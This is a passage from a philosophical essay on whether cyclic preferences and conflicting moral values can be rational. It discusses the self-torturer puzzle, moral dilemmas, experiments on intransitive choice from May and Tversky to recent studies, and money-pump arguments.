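Someone could agree with Broome about "better" and still think that reasonable people can have preferences that form a cycle. The best-known argument for this is a story by the philosopher Warren Quinn, which White (2015) retells in *The Problem of Self-Torture*.

A man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, in steps so small that he can't feel the difference between one and the next. At the start of each week he may try out any settings he likes. The dial then goes back to where it was, and he can either leave it there or turn it up by one. Each time he turns it up he receives $10,000, but he can never turn it down again.

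Every week, turning the dial seems sensible because he will feel no worse and be $10,000 richer. He therefore prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000. By then he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would give it all back to return to 0, so his preferences form a cycle of 1,001 settings. Yet it is hard to say which preference is unreasonable. If his only choice were between settings 500 and 501, few people would blame him for taking the extra money.

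Quinn's solution leaves the man's preferences as they are and constrains what he does. Before he starts, he should choose a setting, say 300, that gives him a good deal of money for tolerable pain, and plan to stop there. When he reaches 300 he will prefer 301, but he foresaw that when he made the plan. Quinn thinks the plan still binds him because the man has learned nothing new.

White objects that this explains too little. Suppose the man never makes a plan. He assumes that he will stop before it gets too bad, turns the dial every week, and ends up at 1,000. He has surely gone wrong, but he hasn't abandoned a plan, because he never had one. Quinn could say that the man's mistake was failing to plan. But White points out that another man who also made no plan might happen to stop at a sensible setting, and he would have avoided the main mistake. White concludes that we should judge the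 man's choices by whatever plan would have been reasonable at the outset, whether or not he adopted it.

In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman look for the mistake in the whole series of choices. As White explains their view, a comfortable life is a vague goal, like writing a good book. An author has to do a lot of typing, but no particular hour of typing is necessary. Similarly, the man has to stop somewhere, but not at any particular setting. If he goes all the way to 1,000, he has been irrational over the whole period without making an irrational choice in any week. Tenenbaum and Raffman also ask what would be wrong if he planned to stop at 25 but changed his mind there and stopped at 26.

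Voorhoeve and Binmore don't accept that the man's preferences are reasonable, and they first object to how the device is described. If setting 0 doesn't hurt, and every setting feels exactly like the one before, then setting 1,000 doesn't hurt either. But it does, so at least one step up the dial must change how he feels. This is true even if his senses are imperfect. A meter that shows only whole kilovolts won't register most small increases in voltage, but at some point its reading has to change from 0 to 1.

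We can repair the story by supposing that some or all steps hurt very slightly more. Perhaps the man has an 82% chance of feeling no discomfort at any given moment at setting 10, and an 81% chance at setting 11. He may still think the difference is trivial compared with $10,000. Voorhoeve and Binmore reply that he is then using the employer's shortcut, ignoring small increases in pain until the pain is unbearable.

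They suggest that he compare each setting, including the money he would have there, with setting 0. He might need $60,000 to accept setting 0 instead of setting 11, but be willing to pay $50,000 to stay at 0 and avoid setting 749. Setting 11 is then better than 749, and because each setting has a single dollar value, his new preferences can't form a cycle. If comparing everything with setting 1,000 gives different results, he should ask which judgements he trusts more and keep adjusting them until the results agree.

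This is good advice for someone who regards his original preferences as a mistake, but it has less force for someone who doesn't. Suppose the method gives 300 as the best setting. If he compares 300 and 301 side by side, he may still prefer 301 with the extra $10,000, without having misjudged the pain. Quinn and his critics agree that he should stop around there, but they disagree about whether he also has to stop wanting the next $10,000.

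### Duties that remain

The mother on the hospital committee believes that she ought to give the last bed to the sicker child and that she ought to give it to her own child. These beliefs conflict, though her preferences may contain no cycle. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in the 1960s that such a conflict doesn't show that either belief is false.

Williams compared conflicts between beliefs with conflicts between desires. If someone believes both that the train leaves at noon and that it leaves at one, finding out the right time destroys the other belief, and it would be odd to regret losing it. But if she wants both to go to a concert and to stay with a friend, she still wants to see the friend after choosing the concert. Williams thought moral conflicts were more like conflicts between desires. When a person acts on one duty, the other leaves a remainder, and the person may feel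 regret or a need to apologise or make amends. For example, a man who misses his daughter's school play to help at a car accident is right to stop, but he still owes her something.

There is a short argument that such conflicts are impossible:

1. The mother ought to give the bed to the sicker child.
2. She ought to give the bed to her own child.
3. If she ought to do one thing and ought to do another, she ought to do both.
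4. If she ought to do something, she can do it.
5. She can't give the one bed to both children.

The first three claims imply that she ought to give the bed to both. The fourth then implies that she can, which contradicts the fifth. Williams gave up the third. This is less drastic than it sounds, because many kinds of advice can't be combined in this way. It may be sensible to accept a job in Leeds and sensible to accept one in Lisbon, but not sensible to accept both.

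The remainder doesn't prove that she has two duties in the full sense, though. Killoren (2012), in *Moral Intuitions, Moral Perceptions, and Moral Dilemmas*, distinguishes his own view from one associated with the philosopher W. D. Ross, on which only provisional duties conflict. For Ross, the father at the accident had a provisional duty to be at the play and a stronger one to help, so his only overall duty was to help. Ross's view explains the apology just as well. Killoren reserves "moral dilemma" for cases in which someone has two absolute obligations and can't meet both, so whatever they do is wrong.

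Killoren thinks such dilemmas may solve an old puzzle. A runaway trolley is about to kill twenty people. In one case, the only way to save them is to throw a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the only way is to push a football player off a bridge into its path. Many people think that one must throw the switch and must not push the man, but nobody has found a moral difference between the cases that most philosophers accept. Killoren suggests that there may be none, and that in both cases one must save the twenty and must also not kill the one.

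This keeps both of the original intuitions, but someone who accepts it also has to believe that throwing the switch is wrong and that pushing the man is a duty, and many people believe neither. Killoren says that his argument isn't decisive.

The same defense doesn't work for the three claims about the drowning child. A person can have two conflicting duties, but one of these claims says that she may buy the suit, which means that she has no duty to give the money away, and she can't both have that duty and lack it.

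### Marcus's test for consistent rules

The logician Ruth Barcan Marcus proposed in 1980 that a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in every situation that arises. She imagined a card game in which two players each turn over a card. Black cards beat red ones, and high cards beat low ones. If a red ten meets a black four, the players can't follow both rules. But with a lucky deal they could finish the game without a clash, so the rules are consistent by her definition. Similarly, a cancelled train might prevent someone from keeping both of her promises, but it would be strange to say that the cancellation made her principles contradictory.

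To test the definition on apples and pears, we have to turn the two preferences into rules. One rule is to take the apple when offered a choice between an apple and a pear, and the other is to take the pear. Taken literally, the definition is too easy to satisfy. It makes these rules consistent because nobody faces the choice in a world without pears. It would also make "always keep your promises" and "always break your promises" consistent, because people could obey both in a world without promises.

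The obvious repair is to require a world in which every rule sometimes applies and none is broken. The apple-and-pear rules then fail the test, because whenever one applies, so does the other. But a cycle still passes, because if shops only ever sold two kinds of fruit at a time, someone could take apples over oranges, oranges over pears, and pears over apples without breaking a rule.

The mother's case depends on how she states her values. If her rules are to give beds to whoever needs them and to protect her own child, she could follow both in a hospital with enough beds, and the conflict is due to bad luck. If she holds that all children's interests must always count equally and also that her own children's must always count for more, the rules conflict whenever she applies either one, and she is in the same position as the person with the fruit.

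So two-way preferences are a poor model for many moral conflicts, in which the rules are compatible enough until something goes wrong. By Marcus's definition, the mother's principles can be consistent, but that does not resolve the conflict she faces with only one bed.

### Refusing to follow the argument

All of these defences use philosophical argument to protect inconsistent values, but the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander tried to do without it. In 2022 he reviewed *What We Owe the Future*, a book by the philosopher William MacAskill that discusses the argument for the Repugnant Conclusion. Alexander felt mugged by this sort of philosophy, because each premise sounded harmless but accepting them all meant giving up something he cared about. If he had to take part in such arguments, he said, he would hold that it is always bad to create lives that are not worth living, and neutral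 or slightly bad to create lives that are worth living but below average. If someone then showed that this position also led to a terrible conclusion, he would refuse to accept that conclusion.

In a sequel he conceded that he had been doing philosophy like everybody else, but said he would rather leave this part of ethics vague until someone found rules that conflicted less with his intuitions. He was confident such rules were possible, because staying with the small, happy world satisfied them perfectly well.

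Carlsmith thinks Alexander is entitled to keep the small world, but that this leaves a lot undecided. If creating a below-average life is slightly bad, Alexander risks the Sadistic Conclusion. If creating one is neutral, he has to accept Benign Addition, the first premise of the argument he wanted to avoid. Keeping the small world settles only a choice among three populations, and Arrhenius's theorem gives little reason to hope that rules for all the others will satisfy everyone's intuitions.

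Carlsmith makes the general point with an example in which someone asks about your preferences over four days. On Monday you say that you prefer the mixed world to the small one, on Tuesday that you prefer the crowded world to the mixed one, and on Wednesday that you prefer the small world to the crowded one. On Thursday you say that you would never have preferences that go in a circle. Each answer pleases the people listening, and nobody takes your money or makes you do anything. But no one could have the preferences you describe, because the first three answers form the kind of circle that the fourth rules out. Refusing to continue the conversation doesn't produce a policy that fits all four answers, and if you recommend your policy to other people as the one without uncomfortable implications, you are misleading them.

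This seems a fair reply to someone who gives all four answers, but it doesn't apply to someone who changes her answer on Thursday, admits that her preferences are circular, and says she can live with it. Carlsmith allows that someone could be like this. She knows which to choose between any two of the three worlds, but he leaves open what she would do if she had to choose among all three at once.

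### Choosing from the whole list

Someone with cyclic preferences needs a rule for choosing, and voting theorists have several, because elections can produce cycles too. The simplest is the top-cycle rule. She finds the smallest group of options such that she prefers every option in the group to every option outside it, then chooses anything from that group. Suppose she prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears and pears to apples, and prefers all three to a quince. The top cycle consists of the apples, oranges and pears, so she may take any of these but not the quince. If her preferences had no cycle, the group would contain only her favourite, so she would choose that.

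If nobody offers her a quince, the group contains every option, so the rule doesn't narrow her choice. No rule based only on the pattern of her preferences can do better. Each of the three fruits beats one of the others and loses to the other, so the pattern gives no reason to pick one over the rest.

The rule excludes no option when the cycle includes all of them, as it does in nearly all the cases that made cycles seem reasonable. The planner's cycle includes all three of her worlds, and Rachels's includes all 26 outcomes. The self-torturer's includes all 1,001 settings, so the rule allows him to choose setting 1,000, the one choice that everyone in the debate agrees he should avoid.

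The rule can also be too generous. The shopper who judged fruit by taste, price and how long it keeps preferred pears to apples because pears won on price and keeping. Suppose the shop also sells a second kind of pear that is slightly worse than the first in all three respects, but still cheaper than apples and longer-lasting. It too beats apples by two criteria to one, which makes a longer cycle:

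apples ≻ oranges ≻ pears ≻ second-best pears ≻ apples

The top-cycle rule therefore lets her buy the second-best pears even though better ones are available. A stricter rule excludes any option if she prefers some other option both to it and to everything she likes less than it. She prefers the second-best pears only to apples, and she prefers the better pears to apples too, so the stricter rule excludes the second-best pears. But apples, oranges and the better pears remain, and the stricter rule can't narrow those down either.

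To get further, she has to use the strength of her preferences. One method is to choose the option whose worst defeat is mildest. The self-torturer would then reject setting 1,000, which loses very badly to 0, and setting 0, which loses badly to settings that pay a great deal for almost no pain. He would end up at a middle setting that no other beats by much. *Betterness, Spectrum Cases and the Challenge to Transitivity in Axiology* makes a similar point about spectrums: there are several ways to decide which outcome is best overall, whether or not "better than" is transitive.

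So a person can keep her cyclic preferences and still choose sensibly from the whole list of options. But wherever the self-torturer stops, he has to pass up another setting that he prefers.

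## Whether people's preferences and moral judgements really form cycles

Philosophers invented the cases of the self-torturer and the planner with three worlds. Such cases can make a cycle seem reasonable, but they don't show that anyone's preferences or judgements actually form one. Temkin's report of what his audiences prefer is closer to evidence, though he never counted their answers. Since the 1950s, psychologists and economists have looked for cycles in experiments, usually by asking people to choose between two options at a time and checking whether their choices fit a single ranking.

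### Choosing a partner

In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), May argued that in many economic situations no utility function describes people's preferences, even approximately. His best-known evidence came from 62 college students, who compared three imaginary marriage partners in pairs.

| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
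| Y | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| Z | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

Like the shopper's three fruits, each partner beats one of the others on two traits out of three. X beats Y on intelligence and money, Y beats Z on intelligence and looks, and Z beats X on looks and money. Seventeen students preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, which is the cycle they would get by always choosing the partner who was better on more traits. Nobody had the opposite cycle, and the other 45 students gave consistent rankings.

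### How mistakes produce cycles

A cycle in someone's choices doesn't prove a cycle in her preferences, because people make mistakes. Suppose a woman ranks apples first, oranges second and pears third, but in any comparison she has a 10% chance of picking the fruit she likes less. If she chooses wrongly only when comparing apples with oranges, her choices still fit a ranking, with oranges first. But if she chooses wrongly only when comparing apples with pears, she appears to prefer apples to oranges, oranges to pears, and pears to apples.

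If *e* is her chance of a slip on each pair, she produces that cycle with probability *e*(1 − *e*)². She produces the reverse cycle if she slips on both of the other pairs but not on this one, which has probability *e*²(1 − *e*). The total is *e*(1 − *e*), or 9% when *e* is 10%, so about nine in a hundred people like her would seem to have cyclic preferences although none of them did. If she chose by tossing a coin, the total would be 25%.

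Slips don't easily explain the cycles of May's students. If the students all slipped equally often on every pair, the chance of having one particular cycle would be at most 4/27, so we would expect at most about nine of the 62 to have the same cycle, but May found 17. People may slip more on some pairs than on others, though. May asked for each comparison only once, so we can't tell how many students would have answered differently if asked again.

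### Gambles built to produce cycles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky dealt with this problem by asking the same people the same questions many times. He designed five gambles to find out whether he could reliably produce cycles, not whether people's preferences are usually transitive.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
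| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky printed each prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Neighbouring discs looked almost the same, so he expected some people to ignore the difference and take the larger prize. The difference in odds between gambles *a* and *e* was obvious, and he expected the same people to take the better odds there. The employer in another of his examples uses the same shortcut to compare job applicants.

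Eighteen Harvard undergraduates came to a first session, and Tversky kept the eight who seemed to choose in this way. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in so that they wouldn't remember their earlier answers. One student took *a* over *b* in 15 of the 20 trials, *b* over *c* in 17, *c* over *d* in 16 and *d* over *e* in 17. But he also took *e* over *a* in 17.

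Tversky counted someone as preferring one gamble to another if he chose it more than half the time. By this standard, six of the eight had cycles, all in the direction Tversky had predicted, and the cycles were statistically significant for five of them. Another student explained that he took the higher prize when the gambles were close and the higher probability when they were far apart. When asked whether this could make his choices intransitive, he said he didn't think so but wasn't sure.

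How often cycles appeared depended on the gaps between the odds and between the prizes. When Tversky tried three sets of gambles on 36 other students, 13 showed the pattern with the original set, 6 with a set that had twice the gaps between the odds, and 8 with a set that had smaller gaps between the prizes. In another experiment, 36 students chose between college applicants with scores for intellect, emotional stability and social skill. Fifteen passed a similar screening, and about 31% of their choices among three applicants formed cycles. The best-fitting transitive model predicted 20%, and the shortcut predicted 30%.

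Tversky selected his participants, so we can't infer from his results how common cycles are. The results could still show that some people have them, if his statistics were right. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed that he had used the wrong probability distribution for his test, and that with the right one only one of his cycles was statistically significant. Few people noticed the correction. *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, reports that researchers had cited it fewer than 25 times in the previous twenty years, and had cited Tversky more than 600 times.

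### A ranking that changes from day to day

Regenwetter and his co-authors also object to counting majorities. In their example, a student, Jim, meets his advisor on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, and each time he offers her a choice between two of three places: the alumni centre, the business library and the coffee shop. Over the term, she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. Jim wonders whether she is rational, but she always picks whichever place is closer to the room where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building each day.

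| Day | Nearest | Next | Furthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni centre | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni centre |
| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni centre | Library |

She has a consistent ranking each day. The cycle appears only when Jim adds up the days, just as majority voting can produce a cycle from voters with consistent rankings. People's tastes also change with their mood and attention, so one of Tversky's students could have had a consistent ranking on each trial and still have made choices that looked cyclic over five weeks.

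We can test whether changing rankings could produce a person's choices. Someone who has a ranking at a given moment can agree with at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle. However much her ranking changes, the frequencies with which she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A can't add up to more than 2. The advisor's frequencies add up to exactly 2, so she passes. Jim envies a friend whose advisor makes the same choices 90%, 90% and 30% of the time. Those frequencies add up to 2.1, which no mixture of rankings could produce, even though the friend's advisor seems more sensible because he usually prefers A to C.

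When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's eight students, six exceeded the limit somewhere, but only one did so by more than chance could explain. Chance could explain the result for the student who took *e* over *a* 17 times. He chose *a* over *c* 70% of the time, *c* over *e* 60% and *e* over *a* 85%. These proportions add up to 2.15, which exceeds the limit of 2 by only three trials out of sixty.

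They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened Illinois undergraduates. One set of gambles copied Tversky's with prizes adjusted for inflation, another had gambles all worth the same on average, and the third offered prizes like sandwiches, coffees and film rentals. Each student made 818 choices. One student had significant cycles in both sets of cash gambles, and nobody else had significant cycles in any set. That is 2 of 54 cases, about as many as chance would produce if everybody's preferences were transitive. They also reanalysed 107 datasets from other experiments, including May's, in which researchers had pooled many people's answers. Only four broke the limit by a significant margin.

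This is good evidence that cycles are rare in choices of this kind, but passing the test doesn't prove that someone's preferences are transitive. Suppose a man always prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears and pears to apples, but picks the wrong fruit by mistake a third of the time. He follows each preference two thirds of the time, so his frequencies are the same as the advisor's. The test detected about 77% of simulated choices that didn't fit any mixture of rankings, so it usually detects larger departures. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a model with cyclic preferences might also fit their data, but they prefer the transitive one because it is simpler and fits nearly everybody.

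Their experiment, like Tversky's, forced people to choose. Someone with a gap in her preferences has to pick one gamble anyway, so her choices can easily form a cycle. Their paper recommends letting people say they have no preference.

### What fast choices reveal

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, try to separate real cycles from noise by using how long people take to choose. Psychologists have known for over a century that people choose more slowly and make more mistakes when the options are close. If mistakes cause most cycles, a typical cycle should include at least one slow choice.

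They checked this in two existing datasets on gambles. In one, people's majority choices formed cycles in about 21% of the places where a cycle was possible, and in 54% of those cycles every choice was fast. In the other, the figures were 15% and 90%. This is a rough check, because a choice counted as "fast" if a person's average time for it was below their own median.

Their main method is stricter. To conclude that someone prefers A to B, they require that for any time limit, she chooses A within that limit at least as often as B. If she picks A more often overall but her quick choices favour B, they draw no conclusion, because many of her choices of A may have been slips. They prove that when a person meets this condition for every pair in a cycle, transitive preferences plus random error could not have produced her choices. The proof assumes that her errors cancel out on average and that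 she takes longer when options are closer in value to her.

The advisor's example shows how this works when someone's ranking changes. Suppose the places are evenly spaced in her ranking each day. On Monday and Friday she picks the alumni centre, which ranks one position above the library. On Wednesday she picks the library, which ranks two positions above the alumni centre. If close calls take her longer, her quickest choices favour the library, so she fails the condition and the method doesn't count her as having a cycle, a question that her choice frequencies left open.

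One real participant, however, met the condition for all three pairs of these gambles:

- a 41% chance of $400
- a 38% chance of $425
- a 35% chance of $450

He chose the first over the second 65% of the time, the second over the third 90%, and the third over the first 60%. These frequencies also add up to 2.15, so on their own they would be weak evidence. This cycle runs in the opposite direction to the one Tversky found. Tversky's students took the larger prize when gambles were close and the better odds when they were far apart. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues find that this man's kind of cycle is among the most common in their data. People accept a series of small cuts in the prize for slightly better odds, then give up all of that improvement at once for a much larger prize.

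The paper says this settles the debate, which seems too strong, since people can choose quickly without thinking carefully. Someone who sometimes looks only at the prizes, because numbers are easy to compare, could make quick mistakes that the method would count as preferences. But many of these cycles are hard to explain as random mistakes. The most likely explanation is still Tversky's, that people ignore small differences but notice large ones. If so, some people do have cyclic preferences of a sort, but it is unclear whether they would want to keep them.

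### Moral judgements that change with the order

Tversky's method of asking the same question repeatedly is awkward to use for moral judgements. Someone asked twenty times whether to push a man off a bridge would remember her first answer and repeat it. Researchers have therefore presented the same case in different ways to different people and compared their answers.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers, other academics and members of the general public pairs of cases like Killoren's two trolley cases. People judged throwing the switch more harshly if they had first read about pushing the man. The order affected the philosophers about as much as the other two groups. It also influenced which general principles the philosophers accepted afterwards, including the principle that it is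 worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect.

In 2015 Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that encouraging careful thought did not remove the effect. They made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. Philosophers also gave different answers to the disease problem depending on whether it mentioned lives saved or deaths, and those who said they were experts on the issue did no better.

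This order effect is probably the closest that experiments have come to finding a person who prefers apples to pears and pears to apples. Each philosopher's judgement seems right to her, but she might well have made the opposite one if she had read the cases in a different order. However, the effect is a difference between groups. A philosopher who reads about the switch first and approves of using it hasn't also disapproved of using it. The experiment suggests that her judgement is partly an accident. She may have had no settled view, in which case she forms one when asked, and the order of the cases determines which one.

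The results are also a problem for reflective equilibrium, the procedure of revising whichever judgement one is less sure of. If the order in which people read the cases changes both their judgements and their principles, two people who start with the same values could end up with different sets of values, each of them consistent.

### Trading soldiers for civilians

Other evidence suggests that moral judgements can be quite orderly. In an experiment published in 2022 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the economist Ricardo Guzmán and colleagues asked participants what would be morally right for a country that is certain to win a war. The country can bomb enemy civilians to end the fighting sooner, and the more civilians it kills, the fewer soldiers die on both sides. The researchers varied how many soldiers each civilian death would save. Unlike the trolley cases,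 this one allows compromises, and many people chose to sacrifice some civilians but not as many as they could.

The researchers then tested whether each person's answers satisfied the generalised axiom of revealed preference. If someone picks one outcome when another is available, we infer that she thinks the one she picked is at least as good. If something better than the other outcome was also available, we infer that she thinks her pick is strictly better than that other outcome. The axiom applies Suzumura's condition to these inferred preferences, so no chain of them may return to its start if any preference in it is strict.

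In an example with invented numbers, a planner faces two wars, and each outcome consists of the numbers of civilians and soldiers she spares, in thousands.

| War | Outcomes available (civilians, soldiers) | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| Northern | (6, 0), (5, 1), (4, 2), (3, 3), (2, 4), (1, 5), (0, 6) | (1, 5) |
| Southern | (4, 0), (3, 2), (2, 4), (1, 6), (0, 8) | (3, 2) |

Neither choice looks odd until we compare them. In the northern war she could have had (3, 3), which is better than (3, 2) because it spares a thousand more soldiers. She chose (1, 5) instead, so she must think that (1, 5) is better than (3, 2). But in the southern war she turned down (1, 6), which is better than (1, 5), in order to have (3, 2). So she must also think that (3, 2) is better than (1, 5):

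(1, 5) ≿ (3, 3) ≻ (3, 2) ≿ (1, 6) ≻ (1, 5)

No ordering of the options can include this chain of preferences. She saved more soldiers when one civilian died for each soldier saved than when one civilian died for every two.

Guzmán and colleagues found that people generally avoided contradictions like this and concluded that they were balancing the two values consistently. This gives some support to the view that conflicting values can be combined without cycles. The mother may well have a fairly stable sense of how much sicker another child must be before she would give up the bed.

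But the condition is easy to meet in some ways. Someone who refuses to bomb civilians whatever the consequences will always meet it, even though they ignore one of the values. Every question also described the same war and changed only the numbers, which makes it easier to apply one standard. The philosophers had to judge cases that differed in kind, or the same case in different words. The two sets of results don't conflict, because a person might weigh lives consistently within each description of a war and still weigh them differently from one description to the next.

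### When people see their own inconsistencies

None of Tversky's students who chose between applicants realised that their preferences were intransitive, and a few denied it so firmly that they asked to see his records. Tversky reports that nearly all of them thought people's preferences are and should be transitive. One student, when faced with his own cycles, said he must have made a mistake somewhere. This would suggest that people's cycles are errors by their own standards.

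The statistician Leonard Savage took this view of himself. His preferences between gambles had once broken one of his own axioms, and in 1954 he wrote that in reversing one of those preferences he had "corrected an error". The axiom says, roughly, that if two gambles have the same result in some circumstance, that result shouldn't affect the choice between them. But when Paul Slovic and Tversky gave people written arguments for and against the axiom in 1974, many who had violated it continued to do so after reading them.

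Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, designed a more thorough test with 110 participants, mostly Ohio State students. First they asked each person which rules she would like her choices to follow. If she accepted transitivity, for example, and had chosen A over B and B over C, the experimenters might use the rule to choose A over C for her and pay her accordingly. She then made 33 choices between gambles that often lead people to break the rules, which is why the researchers had picked them. Finally, they showed her each conflict between a rule she had accepted and her choices. She could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

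About 85% of participants accepted each of the six rules. To check that people weren't just agreeing to everything, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule.

| Rule | Accepted the rule | Accepted its opposite | Broke the rule after accepting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 83% | 11% | 43% |
| Choosing the same way each time | 85% | 5% | 46% |

Under the opposite of transitivity, someone who prefers A to B and B to C must choose C over A. Someone who prefers A to B and also B to A breaks a different rule, which is to choose the same way each time. Nearly half of those who accepted that rule gave different answers to the same question at least once, but only one person in twenty wanted a rule that would reverse their choices. Accepting a rule didn't make people follow it. Across all six rules, people broke the rules they had accepted 30% of the time and the rules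 they had not accepted 24% of the time, which is not a significant difference.

When people saw their conflicts, they responded as follows:

- In 47% of cases they changed their choices to fit the rule.
- In 13% they dropped the rule and kept their choices.
- In 37% they left the conflict as it was.

In the few remaining cases, people changed both the rule and their choices, or changed their choices in a way that still broke the rule. So when people resolved a conflict, they usually kept the rule and gave up the choice, as Savage did. But in more than a third of cases they kept both, even though either could have determined their payment.

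Nielsen and Rehbeck call this last group a puzzle. Some people may have thought the rule was right in general but didn't apply to these gambles. Others may not have cared enough about a few dollars to change anything. Others may have been like the person who hears Carlsmith's argument, admits that her preferences go in a circle and says she can live with it. These percentages combine six rules, only one of which is transitivity, so they don't show how many people would tolerate a cycle.

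The people who changed their choices also may not have done so because they thought harder. In an online version about the axiom that Savage had broken, people who scored lower on a test of careful reasoning were more likely to bring their choices into line with it, and did so quickly. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that this speed may reflect how strongly they felt. But some may have assumed that the rule was the right answer because it looked like one, even though they had been told there were no right or wrong answers.

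Varaine has since worked on a replication of the experiment that pays more attention to differences between the rules. As *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) points out, only a few experiments have tested whether people break such rules by mistake or on purpose. Some researchers, such as Humphrey and Kruse, confront people directly without first asking them to accept a rule in the abstract. This difference in method matters for morals, because people often accept a principle more readily before they see what it implies. Many who agree that it is better to make everyone happier and add more happy people would reconsider when shown the crowded world.

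### From choices to values

Whether a set of choices counts as a cycle or as noise depends partly on what we take preferences to be. The philosopher Donald Davidson thought we have to interpret "preferred to" as transitive, as we do "longer than", because otherwise we couldn't use it to make sense of what people do. Anyone who holds this view strictly will attribute every apparent cycle to error or a change of mind, and no experiment could prove them wrong. Veit (2024), in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, describes the economist Paul Anand's reply that preferences might be more like matches between sports teams, where the best team may regularly lose to a weak team that happens to have the right players to beat it.

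Veit thinks that there is no single correct theory of rationality, and that whether to assume transitivity depends on what a model is for. That is sensible advice for an economist who wants to predict what people will buy, but it is less helpful to the mother, who has to decide what to do with the bed.

Experiments show that other people's judgements shift with irrelevant details, so she has reason to check whether hers do too. She could imagine hearing about the sicker child first, or describe her decision by who would be left without a bed. If she is no longer certain, she may have had less of a conflict than she thought. If she is still certain, she can't learn from the experiments which judgement to give up, or whether to give one up at all.

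A person can admit to a mistake without having settled what he values. Tversky describes a man who goes to buy a basic car for $2,089. Power steering seems worth a little more, and so do a good radio and power brakes, until the car costs $2,593 and he would rather have the basic one. He can see that his preferences form a cycle, but he still has to decide whether he was wrong to want each extra or is wrong now to object to the total.

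Tversky's student was in a similar position. He first blamed his cycle on a mistake. After Tversky explained the shortcut that had produced it, the student said the shortcut was a reasonable way to choose and that he had probably made real decisions that way.

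## Whether keeping inconsistent values has a cost

A trader who knew the cyclic preferences of Tversky's student might be able to take money from him again and again, even though the student saw nothing wrong with the shortcut that produced them. Since the 1950s, philosophers and economists have used this danger to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational.

### Paying to go round in a circle

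Suppose a woman prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears and pears to apples, and will pay 10 cents to swap any fruit for one she prefers. She starts with an apple.

1. A trader offers her a pear for the apple and 10 cents. She prefers pears to apples, so she accepts.
2. He offers her an orange for the pear and 10 cents. She prefers oranges to pears, so she accepts.
3. He offers her the apple back for the orange and 10 cents. She prefers apples to oranges, so she accepts.

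She now has the apple she started with and 30 cents less, and the trader can begin again.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells the earliest example, from 1955, as a story about a corrupt dean. A new full professor earning $5,000 would rather be an assistant professor earning $6,000. He would rather be an associate professor earning $5,500 than take the assistant job, but he prefers his original job to the associate one. The dean takes a $20 bribe for each change of contract, so after three changes the professor is back in his original job and has lost $60.

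The fee can be anything the person would rather keep, such as money, time or sleep. The argument works only if she will give up something, however little, to get a fruit she prefers. Gustafsson thinks this follows from having a strict preference at all, since she must prefer one fruit to the other by some margin.

### Looking ahead

Someone who loses money on these trades may just be short-sighted. If the trader knew which offers were coming and she didn't, her loss would be little evidence about her preferences, so in a fair test she must know about all three offers in advance. For simplicity, suppose that the first two trades are free and the last costs 10 cents.

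She can now reason backwards. If she had the orange, she would pay 10 cents for the apple. Accepting the orange would therefore leave her with the apple and 10 cents less, and she prefers the pear to that. So she swaps the apple for the pear, refuses the orange and pays nothing.

In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz replied by making the trader more persistent. He still makes only three offers, but if she refuses one, he repeats it as his next offer. If she takes the pear and then refuses the orange, he offers the orange again, and she accepts because it is the last offer. So once she has the pear, she can't keep it. She can either end up with the orange or pay for the apple, and she prefers to pay. If she refuses the pear at the start, the same reasoning leads her to an orange. She would rather pay 10 cents and have the apple than end up with an orange, so she accepts all three trades.

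A weak point in this argument is that it requires her to predict what she would do after refusing the first offer, when refusing would be irrational by the argument's own reasoning. Someone who has just acted irrationally has less reason to trust her next choice.

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) avoids this problem by having the trading end as soon as she accepts an offer. Gustafsson uses the same design in his book. She again starts with an apple and knows all the offers in advance.

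| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She pays 10 cents and keeps the apple | She hears offer 2 |
| 2 | She swaps the apple for an orange | She hears offer 3 |
| 3 | She swaps the apple for a pear | She keeps the apple for free |

At offer 3 she would take the pear. She knows this at offer 2, so there she is really choosing between an orange and a pear, and she would take the orange. At offer 1 she is therefore choosing between an orange and an apple that costs her 10 cents, and she pays for the apple. She could have kept the apple for free by refusing every offer, but she knows that she wouldn't have refused them all.

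The argument no longer depends on how she would behave after a mistake. Suppose she could reach offer 3 without making one. She would then choose rationally and take the pear. But she would have foreseen this at offer 2 and should have taken the orange, so she can't reach offer 3 without a mistake. Now suppose that refusing offer 1 isn't a mistake. She would then take the orange at offer 2, although she would rather have paid for the apple, so refusing offer 1 is a mistake.

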